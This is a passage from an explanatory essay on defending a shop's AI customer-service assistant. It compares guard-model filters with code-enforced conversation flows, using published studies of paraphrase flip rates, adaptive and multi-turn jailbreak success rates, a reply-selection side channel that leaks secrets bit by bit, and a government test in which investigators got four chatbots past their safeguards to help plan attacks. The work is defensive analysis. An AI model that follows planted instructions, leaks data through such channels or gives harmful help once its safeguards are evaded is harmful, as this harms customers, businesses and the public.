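Someone who checks every member of R therefore knows that no message can produce anything outside R. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model interprets the message, so it would hold even if an attacker fully controlled the model's choice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the model in their action-selector pattern to a "switch" statement, which picks one of several listed branches in a program.

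A similar argument applies to actions that the code intercepts as they happen. Amer and colleagues distinguish a guard, which judges a program before it runs, from a monitor, which watches each action and can stop it. No guard can determine for every program, from its text alone, whether the program will ever take a harmful action. A monitor with a list of harmful actions does not need to predict them, because it can block each one when the program attempts it. It also never stops a program that behaves properly. This works only if the monitor observes every action, can stop each one in time, and has a correct list.

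The shop's payment function can meet these conditions if it is the only way to pay a refund. If the assistant can also issue refunds through a staff tool, the payment function's 30-day check does not constrain those refunds.

Combinations of replies are also harder to check than single replies. A lawyer can read a shop's 40 pre-written replies in an afternoon, but there are 40⁵, or about 102 million, possible sequences of five replies. "Yes, that's included" is harmless by itself but can cost the shop money if it follows the wrong question. The shop can avoid many such problems by writing replies that make sense without the previous message, such as "Delivery is included in the price of this lamp."

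A series of replies can also carry information that no single reply contains. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the worst case, two permitted replies are enough to reveal a secret one bit at a time, if the model has access to the secret and selects replies as the user directs. With 40 permitted replies, each selection can carry up to log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits. The simplest remedy is to keep secrets away from the model that selects the replies. If its input contains only the customer's own messages, it has no one else's information to reveal.

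### Where the guarantee stops

If the model writes the replies, R includes everything the model can write, and the guarantee covers only the application's actions. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on tool calls do not stop planted text from causing a misleading summary, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this problem from their aims. For example, a customer may use her lamp outdoors because a reply wrongly said it was safe, even though the application took no action.

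A customer can also get a permitted action by lying. Suppose the shop's refund flow pays as soon as a customer reports that a lamp arrived broken. A customer with an intact lamp can say that hers is broken, and the application will pay her as designed. She hasn't attacked the model, and an input filter would have no reason to block her message. To catch the lie, the shop would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as the returned lamp, just as it would if a human clerk handled the refund.

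Systems that label data by its origin, such as CaMeL and FIDES, guarantee something only if the labels are right. Most of them treat whatever the user enters as trusted. If a member of staff pastes a supplier's email into the conversation, such a system labels the supplier's words as trusted, and later checks rely on that wrong label even when they work correctly. Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail at labelling, because it is hard to assign labels where real systems meet. Correct labels still don't close the side channels that CaMeL's developers found in their own system.

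The hardest tasks require the application to act on untrusted text. Suppose a supplier emails the shop that a delivery will arrive on Friday instead of Tuesday, and the assistant is supposed to update the delivery date. The supplier is an outsider, but the task requires letting the email change the shop's records. Code can restrict the change to one field, accept only dates within the next month, and check that the order belongs to that supplier, but it can't verify that the delivery will arrive on Friday. The application can ask a person to confirm the change, but an attacker can try to deceive that person too. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks developers can secure.

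### An output filter with 40 approved sentences

Filters and flow control are less distinct than the argument so far suggests, because some filters can also give guarantees. Suppose the shop lets the model write freely but adds an output filter that passes only 40 approved sentences. The customer can never receive anything else. A flow with 40 pre-written replies gives the same guarantee about single replies.

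Glukhov and colleagues describe a similar scheme, in which a classifier picks the most suitable template from a vetted collection. They note that this limits the whole text to approved templates, whereas an ordinary filter only restricts the content a text may include. Enforcing the limit requires only comparing strings, not interpreting the language.

A filter that passes only approved sentences would work badly as a product. If the approved sentence is "Your lamp should arrive on Tuesday" and the model writes "Your lamp is due on Tuesday", the filter blocks a correct answer. A controlled flow avoids this by having the model choose an approved reply by its name or number.

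The filter also doesn't check whether an approved sentence is true at that moment. "We have paid your refund" would pass whether or not the shop had paid. In a flow, the developer can write the code to send that sentence only after the payment succeeds. The developer could give the filter access to the payment records, but the filter would then be acting as a dialogue manager.

### A flow that begins with a classifier

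Flow control doesn't remove the need to interpret language. An assistant that routes messages by intent uses a classifier, and most objections to filters also apply to that classifier. It is trained on examples, it can misread unusual phrasing, and an attacker can search for messages that it mislabels.

Controlling the application's flow can limit the result of a mistake. If the classifier misclassifies a customer's question about an election as one about delivery, the customer gets the delivery policy. If a guard model wrongly passes the same question, the main model may write anything about the election. However, a mistake in a controlled flow can still do as much harm as the worst step the classifier can select. If the flow closes a customer's account as soon as the classifier selects "close account", one misclassification could do more harm than a rude reply would.

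The two hard cases suggest a comparison by what happens to the unforeseen and what one mistake can cause, whatever the developer calls the component:

| Design | A message or reply that nobody foresaw | Worst result of one mistake by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model that checks free replies and tool calls | Goes through unless the guard flags it | Any reply or tool call the main model can produce |
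| Output filter with 40 approved sentences | The filter blocks it | An approved sentence at the wrong moment |
| Flow with only pre-written replies | The customer gets a fixed refusal or the wrong flow | The most harmful step that the code permits |
| Flow that falls back on the model | The model answers it | Any reply, and any action left to the model |

The last design is more like the first than the other flow design. If the model handles every message that doesn't match a flow, a developer can write 200 careful flows and still have no guarantee about replies.

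Refusing unforeseen requests also has risks. Amer and colleagues argue that developers can't assume it is harmless to block an acceptable reply, because the reply may contain a warning that somebody needs. Suppose a customer writes that her new lamp smells of burning. If no flow covers this, the assistant may answer "I can help with orders, deliveries and refunds." An unrestricted model would very probably tell her to unplug the lamp. The shop can add a flow for safety problems, but only if somebody anticipates them.

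### The comparison with SQL injection

Supporters of flow control often point to SQL injection, the older attack in which people type database commands into web forms. Parameterised queries prevent it wherever programmers use them correctly. For the shop's orders, such a query might be:

```
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command before it puts the user's text in place of the question mark. The program doesn't have to recognise a malicious entry, because no entry can change that structure.

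Narisetty and colleagues list other weaknesses in which programs confused data with commands, including flaws in memory handling and in web pages. They argue that in each case "detection lost and structure won". Willison argues that parameterised queries are perfect when programmers apply them correctly, and that a defence that stopped only 99% of SQL injections would have left every online database unsafe. He therefore rejects the common claim that a filter which works 99% of the time is worthwhile because no security measure is perfect.

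Programmers still make mistakes with parameterised queries, but a programmer who finds a query without parameters can fix it, which secures that query against every possible input. A developer who retrains a filter to catch an attack it missed doesn't learn how many other attacks it still misses.

The same solution doesn't work for natural language because it has no grammar that separates instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that current models don't reliably separate the two, and that neither prompting nor further training fixes this.

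A customer's message to an assistant should change what the assistant does, whereas her name should never change the structure of a database query. If she writes "please leave it with my neighbour", the application has to treat her words as an instruction. A perfect separation of instructions from data inside the model would stop her from asking for anything, unless the separation also accounted for which instructions each person is entitled to give.

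Flow control therefore applies the principle of a parameterised query outside the model. The developer fixes the refund procedure in advance, and the model supplies only a flow's name and an order number, much as a web form supplies a value to a query. The comparison holds for the order of the steps and for checks against the shop's records, but not for freely worded replies, which have no fixed structure to protect. A flow will also process a false claim, just as a parameterised query will look up a false name.

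The history is also selective. Identifying email spam also depends on meaning, yet providers still control it largely by detection. People tolerate the misses because each one usually wastes only a few seconds. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre applies similar reasoning to language models. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, it urges developers to treat a model as a "confusable deputy", a system that has real authority but that outsiders can mislead, and to design the rest of the system so that a misled model can do little damage.

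## How each copes when ordinary users rephrase

Filters and intent classifiers may give inconsistent results when the same customer request or model answer is worded differently. Researchers have measured this inconsistency in both kinds of system, though with quite different tests.

### The same reply in different words

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether guard models give the same verdict on replies with the same meaning. The guards return a safety score from 0 to 1, and a reply passes at 0.5 or above. In one example, a guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Both sentences are refusals, but a filter built on this guard would block the second.

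The test covered six open guard models: a smaller and a larger version each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. It had four steps:

1. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech.
2. The same model rephrased each reply several times, with instructions to keep its meaning and tone.
3. The same model compared each paraphrase with the original and discarded those it judged to have a different meaning.
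4. Each guard scored the originals and the remaining paraphrases.

The label flip rate is the share of original replies for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for three bands, according to the guard's score for the original reply:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
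|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, because a small change in score can cross 0.5. Flips in the confidently unsafe band are more worrying. For half of the replies that the larger Llama Guard had rated confidently unsafe, a filter would block the original but pass at least one paraphrase. The opposite error affected fewer than 1% of confidently safe replies.

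The guards reversed their ratings more often when the replies used an unusual style. Pinneri and Louizos also had replies rewritten as pirate talk, legalese, melodrama and Shakespearean English, and the six guards reversed their ratings on between 6% and 49% of the replies they had confidently rated safe. Many companies give their assistants a distinctive voice, and some need legal wording, although few would want pirate talk.

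People wrote and checked two further sets of paraphrases, one of refusals and one of agreements. The larger Llama Guard gave every refusal an average score above 0.95 across the prompts. But for at least one prompt, its scores for "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" and the standard refusal differed by 0.96. An output filter might therefore occasionally block a polite refusal because of its wording.

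### How far to trust the flip rates

A flip rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all paraphrases get through, because a single flip is enough to count the whole set. If each of n paraphrases flips independently with probability q, then:

label flip rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With ten paraphrases and a 5% chance of a flip for each, the rate is about 40%.

The rates for unsafe replies may also rest on very few texts. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many replies were in each band, and the 60% for the larger Granite Guardian could be 3 out of 5. Among all replies that the larger Llama Guard scored below 0.5, the flip rate was 59.09%, which could be 13 out of 22 or a larger multiple of it. If it was 13 out of 22, the true rate could be from about 39% to 77%.

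The rates for safe replies are probably much more precise. Granite Guardian must have had at least 1,500 replies in its confidently safe band, since one flip among fewer would have produced a rate higher than its 0.06%.

Some of the flips may be correct responses to a change in meaning. Pinneri and Louizos checked their automatic judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When the judge labelled two sentences as having the same meaning, the human ratings agreed in only 64% of cases. Accepting only verdicts with at least 95% confidence raised this to 83%, but the paper describes that step as optional. In one of its examples, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the larger Llama Guard's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence allows authorised people in, so there is some reason for the score to differ.

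The study is direct evidence only about output filters, because it paraphrased replies and not users' messages. A customer's wording can still affect an output filter indirectly, since "refund pls" may lead the model to word its answer differently. Input filters often use similar guard models, so they are probably sensitive to wording too, but this experiment didn't measure how sensitive. It also used replies about social groups, which are very different from replies about lamps and refunds. All six guards it tested are older than Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard 2.0, which may do better.

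### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to score paraphrases more alike. Their method needs no human labels. For each set of paraphrases it calculates a target score t, then adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance between its scores p₁ to pₙ and the target:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

A guard can be perfectly consistent by calling everything safe, and using the mean of each guard's own scores as the target made the guards more lenient. Some no longer rated any reply confidently unsafe, and average accuracy fell slightly on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human labels.

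The researchers therefore chose the target according to how the scores were spread. They first converted each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the differences near 0 and 1. Then they set the target as follows:

- If a few scores are unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile.
- If a few scores are unusually low, the target is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile.

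Suppose five versions of a reply score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. The mean is 0.37, but the first rule sets the target at 0.12. Training then pushes the two high scores down, so the guard should end up blocking all five versions.

The second rule can do harm. If the guard passes four versions of a hateful reply with scores of about 0.9 and catches a fifth with a score of 0.1, the target is about 0.9, and training pushes the guard to pass the fifth version too. The method uses no labels that would show which verdict is right. The smaller ShieldGemma became much more consistent but barely more accurate: its average flip rate fell from 35.0% to 6.5%, while its accuracy on BeaverTails rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%.

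For the larger Llama Guard, Pinneri and Louizos report that training lowered the average flip rate from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%. But the average flip rate is a poor summary because it gives the three bands equal weight, however few replies each contains. The 24.7% reported after training also doesn't match the separate rates for the three bands, which average 27.8%.

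A bigger problem is that a reply can change bands without any change in the guard's verdict. The paper demonstrates this with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides every log-odds value by the same constant. A constant above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so no verdict changes. For the larger ShieldGemma, this correction lowered the average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1%.

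It is more informative to divide the replies at 0.5, the score at which the filter switches from blocking to passing. The paper's appendix gives these rates before and after training:

| Guard model | Flips among replies rated unsafe | Flips among replies rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.54% → 1.59% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.29% → 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.48% → 2.33% |
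| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.28% → 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.09% → 1.78% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.84% → 3.56% |

Measured this way, training helped every guard with unsafe replies, but it helped the larger Llama Guard much less than one would expect from the headline figure. After training, each guard still flipped on at least a third of the replies it rated unsafe. Five of the six also flipped on a larger share of the replies they rated safe, so a shop that used this training might see a few more answers blocked.

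### The same request in different words

Any test of intent recognition is partly a test of rephrasing, because each label covers several differently worded messages. In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails on 231 messages from bank customers, with at most three messages for each of 77 intents. The best model, text-davinci-003, produced the exact label for 77% of the messages. When the program also accepted labels similar to the right one, accuracy rose to 82%. The same change raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy much more, from 38% to 73%.

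Accuracy also depended heavily on the number of example messages. With exact matching, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell from 77% to 65% when the developer supplied three examples per intent, and to 50% with one. A developer who writes a single example for each flow is therefore likely to have trouble with other phrasings. The program sometimes recovered from a wrong label, since it chose the right next step for 84% of messages when it accepted similar labels.

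Those models are long out of date, but intent recognition is still not a solved problem. In *TRACER*, Rida (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label 3,080 messages from Banking77, a public collection with 77 intents, and 81.0% of the labels were correct. This score can't be used to measure progress since 2023, because text-davinci-003 had example messages for every intent, whereas Sonnet seems to have worked mainly from a list of intent names. Examples still help, and *RuleChef* (2026) cites specialised classifiers that reach 86% to 87% on all 77 intents after training on ten examples of each.

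Accuracy also depends heavily on how similar the intents are. *RuleChef* reports that the language model Kimi-K2 labelled over 98% of 200 Banking77 messages correctly when they covered only 25 of the intents. The number of intents can't fully explain accuracy, since Sonnet scored 93.1% in Rida's test on CLINC150, which has 150 intents on many different subjects. Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with much broader categories. All of their methods could easily tell mathematics, code and ordinary prose apart, but their performance differed on finer distinctions.

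This helps the shop, whose customers mostly ask about orders, deliveries and refunds. The developer can also make the task easier by merging intents that customers' wording doesn't clearly separate. "Where's my money?" might be a new refund request or a question about a refund already on its way. A single refund flow can check which by looking up the order, so the classifier doesn't have to tell the two apart. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a bank's assistant that uses only a few broad intents, such as payment and inquiry, and labels "pay people I owe" as a payment.

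Rida shows how much difference wording can make to a small classifier. He trained one on Sonnet's labels and added a second component that estimates whether the classifier will agree with Sonnet on each new message. Two messages with the same correct route got very different scores:

- "I returned an item but don't see it on my account?" scored 0.95.
- "Why hasn't my return cleared my account?" scored 0.00.

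This system sends a message to Sonnet when the score is low, so an unusual phrasing may require an extra call to a larger model but doesn't immediately send the customer to the wrong place. With the strictest setting, the small classifier handled 83.2% of messages, and the combined system got 81.6% of all messages right, about the same as Sonnet alone. Rida chose the message pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how often rephrasing causes such a change.

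Sonnet also produced seven labels that weren't on CLINC150's list. Ordinary code can catch such labels by comparing each one with the list, but it can't catch a valid label that is wrong for the message.

### Staying on topic and choosing a permitted service

Current evidence suggests that a system prompt alone is a weak way to keep an assistant on its subject. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models given a specific job accept requests that belong to it and refuse others. Even the strongest models were far from reliable, although adding reminders to the prompt substantially improved refusals. Newer models may do better.

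Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Response*, compared rules in the prompt with rules in code. They wrote 600 artificial customer-service requests based on patterns at a real financial institution, and used 200 of them for the main comparison. For each request, the application had to choose one of five services and, where necessary, an investment fund or other item. It also had to follow rules about the customer's identity and permissions and whether the service was available. If the rules didn't allow the request, the application had to ask for clarification, postpone the request, hand it to a person or reject it.

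In one version, the model proposed a service and an item, and code applied the rules. In another, the model received the same rules in its prompt and made the whole decision. A third had no explicit rules. All three used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Design | Fully correct, out of 200 requests | Forbidden requests sent to a service |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied by code | 97.5% | 0 of 166 |
| Rules in the prompt | 95.5% | 1 of 166 |
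| No explicit rules | 41.0% | 127 of 166 |

The last column also includes requests from a second test, which had 40 pairs of requests with the same wording but different circumstances, such as whether the customer had permission. The version with rules in the prompt got all 40 pairs right, and the one with rules in code got 37. The difference between the two on the main test could easily be due to chance (p = 0.344). So in this experiment, with a current model and short, clear rules, putting the rules in the prompt worked about as well as putting them in code.

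Code changed which kinds of mistake were possible. Four of the code version's five errors on the main test, and all three of its failures on the pairs, came from confusing account analysis with information lookup. In those cases the customer would have reached the wrong service, but one that the rules permitted. The zero in the table follows from how the program works, provided the rules and the customer's records are correct. The other version's single failure is a measurement from 166 cases, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

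Each test case involved a single decision, so the 97.5% doesn't apply to a whole conversation. If a refund needed four such decisions and errors were independent, the application would get all four right about 90% of the time.

### What a mistake costs

At 82% accuracy, an application would mislabel 180 of every 1,000 messages. If the code allows only branches the developer has written, each of those messages still leads to one of them. A customer who wanted a refund might get the delivery policy, notice the mistake and try again. In NeMo Guardrails, however, a wrong label may match no flow, and the model could then answer some of the 180 messages freely.

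The application can prevent some misrouting by asking a question when it is uncertain. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes a classifier that passes a message on if its confidence is above 0.85. Otherwise, the system either asks the user to rephrase or rewrites the message itself, then tries again. The Clarify command that Bocklisch and colleagues built into Rasa's system is often more helpful than a request to rephrase, because it offers the likely choices to a customer who may not know how else to say what she wants.

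Clarifying questions don't catch mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. If it interprets "cancel it" as referring to the order when the customer meant the delivery slot, and its confidence is high, the application won't ask unless the flow requires confirmation. The shop should therefore require confirmation for any step that is hard to undo, such as cancelling an order. It can skip confirmation for a question about delivery times, because the customer loses only a few seconds if the answer is wrong.

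With ordinary customers, a filter's mistakes are probably much less frequent than routing errors. A filter can wrongly pass an unacceptable reply only if the model writes one, and current models seldom do so in response to an ordinary question. Suppose the model writes one unacceptable reply in 1,000, and an output filter misses half of them because of their wording. Then one customer in 2,000 receives such a reply, whereas 360 in 2,000 reach the wrong branch if routing is 82% accurate, and 40 do if it is 98% accurate.

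But when the filter does miss something, which is rare, the customer sees whatever the model wrote and may have no way of noticing the mistake. If the model tells her that the shop has extended its refund deadline to 90 days, she has good reason to believe it and may return the lamp too late. With flow control, a customer who asks about a refund might receive delivery times instead, but she knows at once that something has gone wrong. For ordinary users, flow control tends to produce more mistakes than filtering, but they are easier to notice and repair.

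### Why the error rates aren't comparable

The 50% flip rate for Llama Guard and the 82% accuracy for NeMo Guardrails can't be compared directly because they measure different things. A flip rate counts a set of paraphrases as a failure if any verdict changes, even if the original verdict was wrong. Accuracy is the share of individual messages whose verdict matches the correct label.

The same "at least one" rule greatly changes how an intent classifier's results look. If the classifier labels 82% of messages correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels at least one of ten phrasings is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. That looks worse than any of the guards' rates for confidently unsafe replies, even though the classifier's accuracy on individual messages is still 82%. In practice, errors cluster around difficult intents, so the true figure would probably be lower.

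The two experiments also used different texts. Pinneri and Louizos had a model rephrase replies to prompts about social groups, while Rebedea and colleagues used customers' messages about banking. Neither experiment shows whether a guard or an intent classifier copes better with the same rephrased message.

The shop could test both designs by collecting several hundred real requests and having people write ten versions of each, with a second person checking that the meaning hasn't changed. It could then run every version through both designs and record whether each reply was correct, wrong but permitted, a refusal, or something the shop would never have approved.

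## How each holds up against hostile users and planted instructions

A hostile user also rephrases, but she keeps only the phrasings that work, so the average error rate on ordinary messages is a poor guide to how often she succeeds. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after each failure, are the better test. But researchers more often use static tests because these are easy to run and repeat. In a static test, the defence faces a fixed set of attacks, many of them older than the defence.

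### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran a static test of ten open guard models as input filters, which read and label users' messages. Of the 1,445 messages, 1,300 came from public collections and Young created the other 145 for the study.

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalises best to unfamiliar attacks.

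These figures are hard to interpret because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that let every message through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

Comparing how many harmful prompts each guard caught is more useful. Young doesn't report this separately for the two sets, but his totals allow a rough estimate. It is only rough because one line in his breakdown of the prompts doesn't match the totals.

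| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% | 65.7% |
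| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |

Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten of the public attacks but about a third of the new ones, so it did get worse at catching attacks. The larger Llama Guard's accuracy also fell by 26 points, but its ability to catch attacks may not have declined. It caught about a fifth of them in both sets, and the harmless chats in the public set raised its score there.

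Granite Guardian 3.2 was consistent, catching about half of the attacks in each set, and Young suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where developers expect new attacks. But it also blocked about a third of the harmless messages, which would be hard for a shop to accept.

This guard caught 49.9% of the harmful prompts and passed only 12.5%. Its other errors, about 38% of the harmful prompts, were apparently answers in which Young's program found no clear verdict. If an application blocked every message without a clear verdict, this guard would stop 87.5% of the harmful prompts but also about 34% of the harmless ones. So the developer has to decide what happens to a message when the guard's answer makes no sense, and letting it through by default benefits a hostile user.

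Young also found that two of the guards sometimes answered a harmful request instead of judging it. Granite Guardian 3.2 did this in 11.1% of its responses and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard in 13.6%. He considers this worse than an ordinary miss, because the guard itself produces harmful text. That is true if the application shows the guard's text to anyone, but if the code accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" and discards everything else, nobody sees it.

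### Why the scores fell

One possible explanation is contamination. A guard trained on the public prompts could recognise them without being able to judge similar ones. Some of the public attacks date from 2022 and 2023, so developers had plenty of time to collect them. Young thinks the results fit this explanation but acknowledges he can't prove it.

The new prompts may also be harder. Most public prompts ask openly for something harmful, whereas the new ones leave the harm implicit, and Young chose kinds of attack that he expected to work. Some of his printed examples could come from an honest employee, so a guard that passes them isn't clearly wrong. Telling the two explanations apart would require new prompts that ask for harm as openly as the public ones do. If Qwen3Guard still caught 90% of those, contamination couldn't be the main cause.

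The new set is small, so each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. Qwen3Guard's true accuracy on prompts like these could be anywhere from about 26% to 42%, far below 91%. The margin is too wide to rank guards with close scores, such as the two Granite models at 46.9% and 49.7%.

Combining several of these guards would help less than their separate scores suggest, because at least seven of the ten failed on each of 291 prompts, a fifth of the set.

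Some of the variation came not from attackers but from the developer's choice of template, the text that wraps each message and tells the guard what to do. Young tried seven templates on five of the guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point, but the smaller ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

### Attackers who know the defence

Young sent every guard the same prompts and never revised a prompt after it failed. Adaptive attackers do much better. Narisetty and colleagues recount that in 2025 researchers attacked twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, though the original tests of most had found almost no successful attacks. Those original results may have been accurate, but they measured resistance to attacks chosen in advance.

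The defence did far better in Anthropic's tests of its weapons classifiers. Sharma and colleagues had people attack the 2025 prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them found a single method that made the model answer most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as it would without the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the 2026 successor, in which no attack got comparably detailed answers to all eight test questions.

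These results are consistent with the 90% figure because the two measures are very different. Anthropic's testers had to find one method that worked on nearly every question, so a method that got a full answer to one question and vague answers to the rest didn't count. That is a sensible measure for weapons, where a person needs many correct answers in a row, but it is much too lenient for the shop, which could be embarrassed by a screenshot of one reply.

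The 2025 result also has a serious limitation, because that prototype would have refused far too much ordinary traffic to be offered to customers. The 2026 result is more relevant because the successor refuses very little. Testers had no success against it in 1,700 hours, but a successful method may still exist. If testers found such methods at a constant rate, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one every 570 hours.

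The developers ran both sets of tests themselves, on filters for a narrow subject, with a large budget for training data. The results show that a filter can hold up well against determined attackers, but they are weak evidence of how well a guard model would hold up if a shop downloaded it and used it to enforce its own policy.

### Attacks spread over several messages

An attacker who gets a refusal can continue the conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network equipment company Cisco, compared attacks in a single message with attacks over several messages. They tested 15 commercial models, sending each one 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks. The figures below are attack success rates per attempt:

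| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.89% |

Cisco had found the same pattern in eight models that anyone can download. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks, and up to 92.78% of the time (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

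Amazon's three Nova models reversed this pattern, resisting the longer attacks 26 to 35 points better than the single prompts. Conley and Chang present their results as comparative, not causal, so the extra messages alone may not explain the gap between the columns. They also deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't indicate how often real attacks succeed.

The multi-turn figures are less precise than 6,986 attacks would normally make them. The attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model, and attempts within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 is probably too large to be chance, but the difference between 12% and 13% for two other models is not meaningful.

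Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have, so their figures show the share of attacks that an application's own defences would have to stop. A shop that built on GPT-5.4 would need its filters to stop about a quarter of the attacks in Cisco's multi-turn collection. A developer who switched off Grok's reasoning to get faster replies might not expect attacks to succeed twice as often.

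A filter that reads each message alone can easily miss an attack spread over ten messages. Guards that read the whole conversation, such as Qwen3Guard and Anthropic's exchange classifier, at least receive the text needed to detect it. In the shop's refund flow, the length of the conversation doesn't affect the payment, because the code takes the purchase date from the shop's records.

### A covert test of four chatbots

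MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes a test of finished products in spring 2026. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan an attack. They gave two of the chatbots, chosen at random, a scenario about an explosive device, and gave the other two a scenario about the electrical grid.

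The safeguards sometimes worked on all four chatbots. The chatbots refused requests, and the companies' systems removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though the investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that the companies didn't know about the tests while they were happening.

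The attackers achieved all four goals, but with so few trials, the true success rate for attackers like these could be as low as about 40%. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare the chatbots. The trials still showed that people without inside help could get past each product's safeguards within a day.

The GAO's result doesn't show which safeguard failed, because the investigators tested whole chatbots and could observe only the combined effect of training, filters and account monitoring. The result also doesn't conflict with Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, since neither of the GAO's scenarios involved the kinds of weapon that those filters cover.

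The chatbot versions the GAO tested were already old when it published its report in November. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. In IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), Google says it has since improved its safeguards, and the other three companies make similar claims.

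OpenAI also took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and replayed them on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has checked this result. The replay was a static test, whereas the investigators had originally revised their requests in response to an older model's answers and would have revised them differently against the new one. A better result on replayed requests was therefore to be expected, and it doesn't show how long the same people would need to get similar responses from GPT-6 Astra.

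Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots gave the investigators anything that an ordinary web search wouldn't. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its investigation. Such a comparison matters more for judging the danger to the public than for judging the safeguards, because the companies meant the safeguards to withhold this information even if it was available elsewhere.

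IBTimes UK also reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. A check that runs after the conversation can prevent the next attack from the same account, but the user has already read the replies.

A year earlier, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already concluded that no generative AI system of the time was immune to misuse.

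### What repeated attempts add

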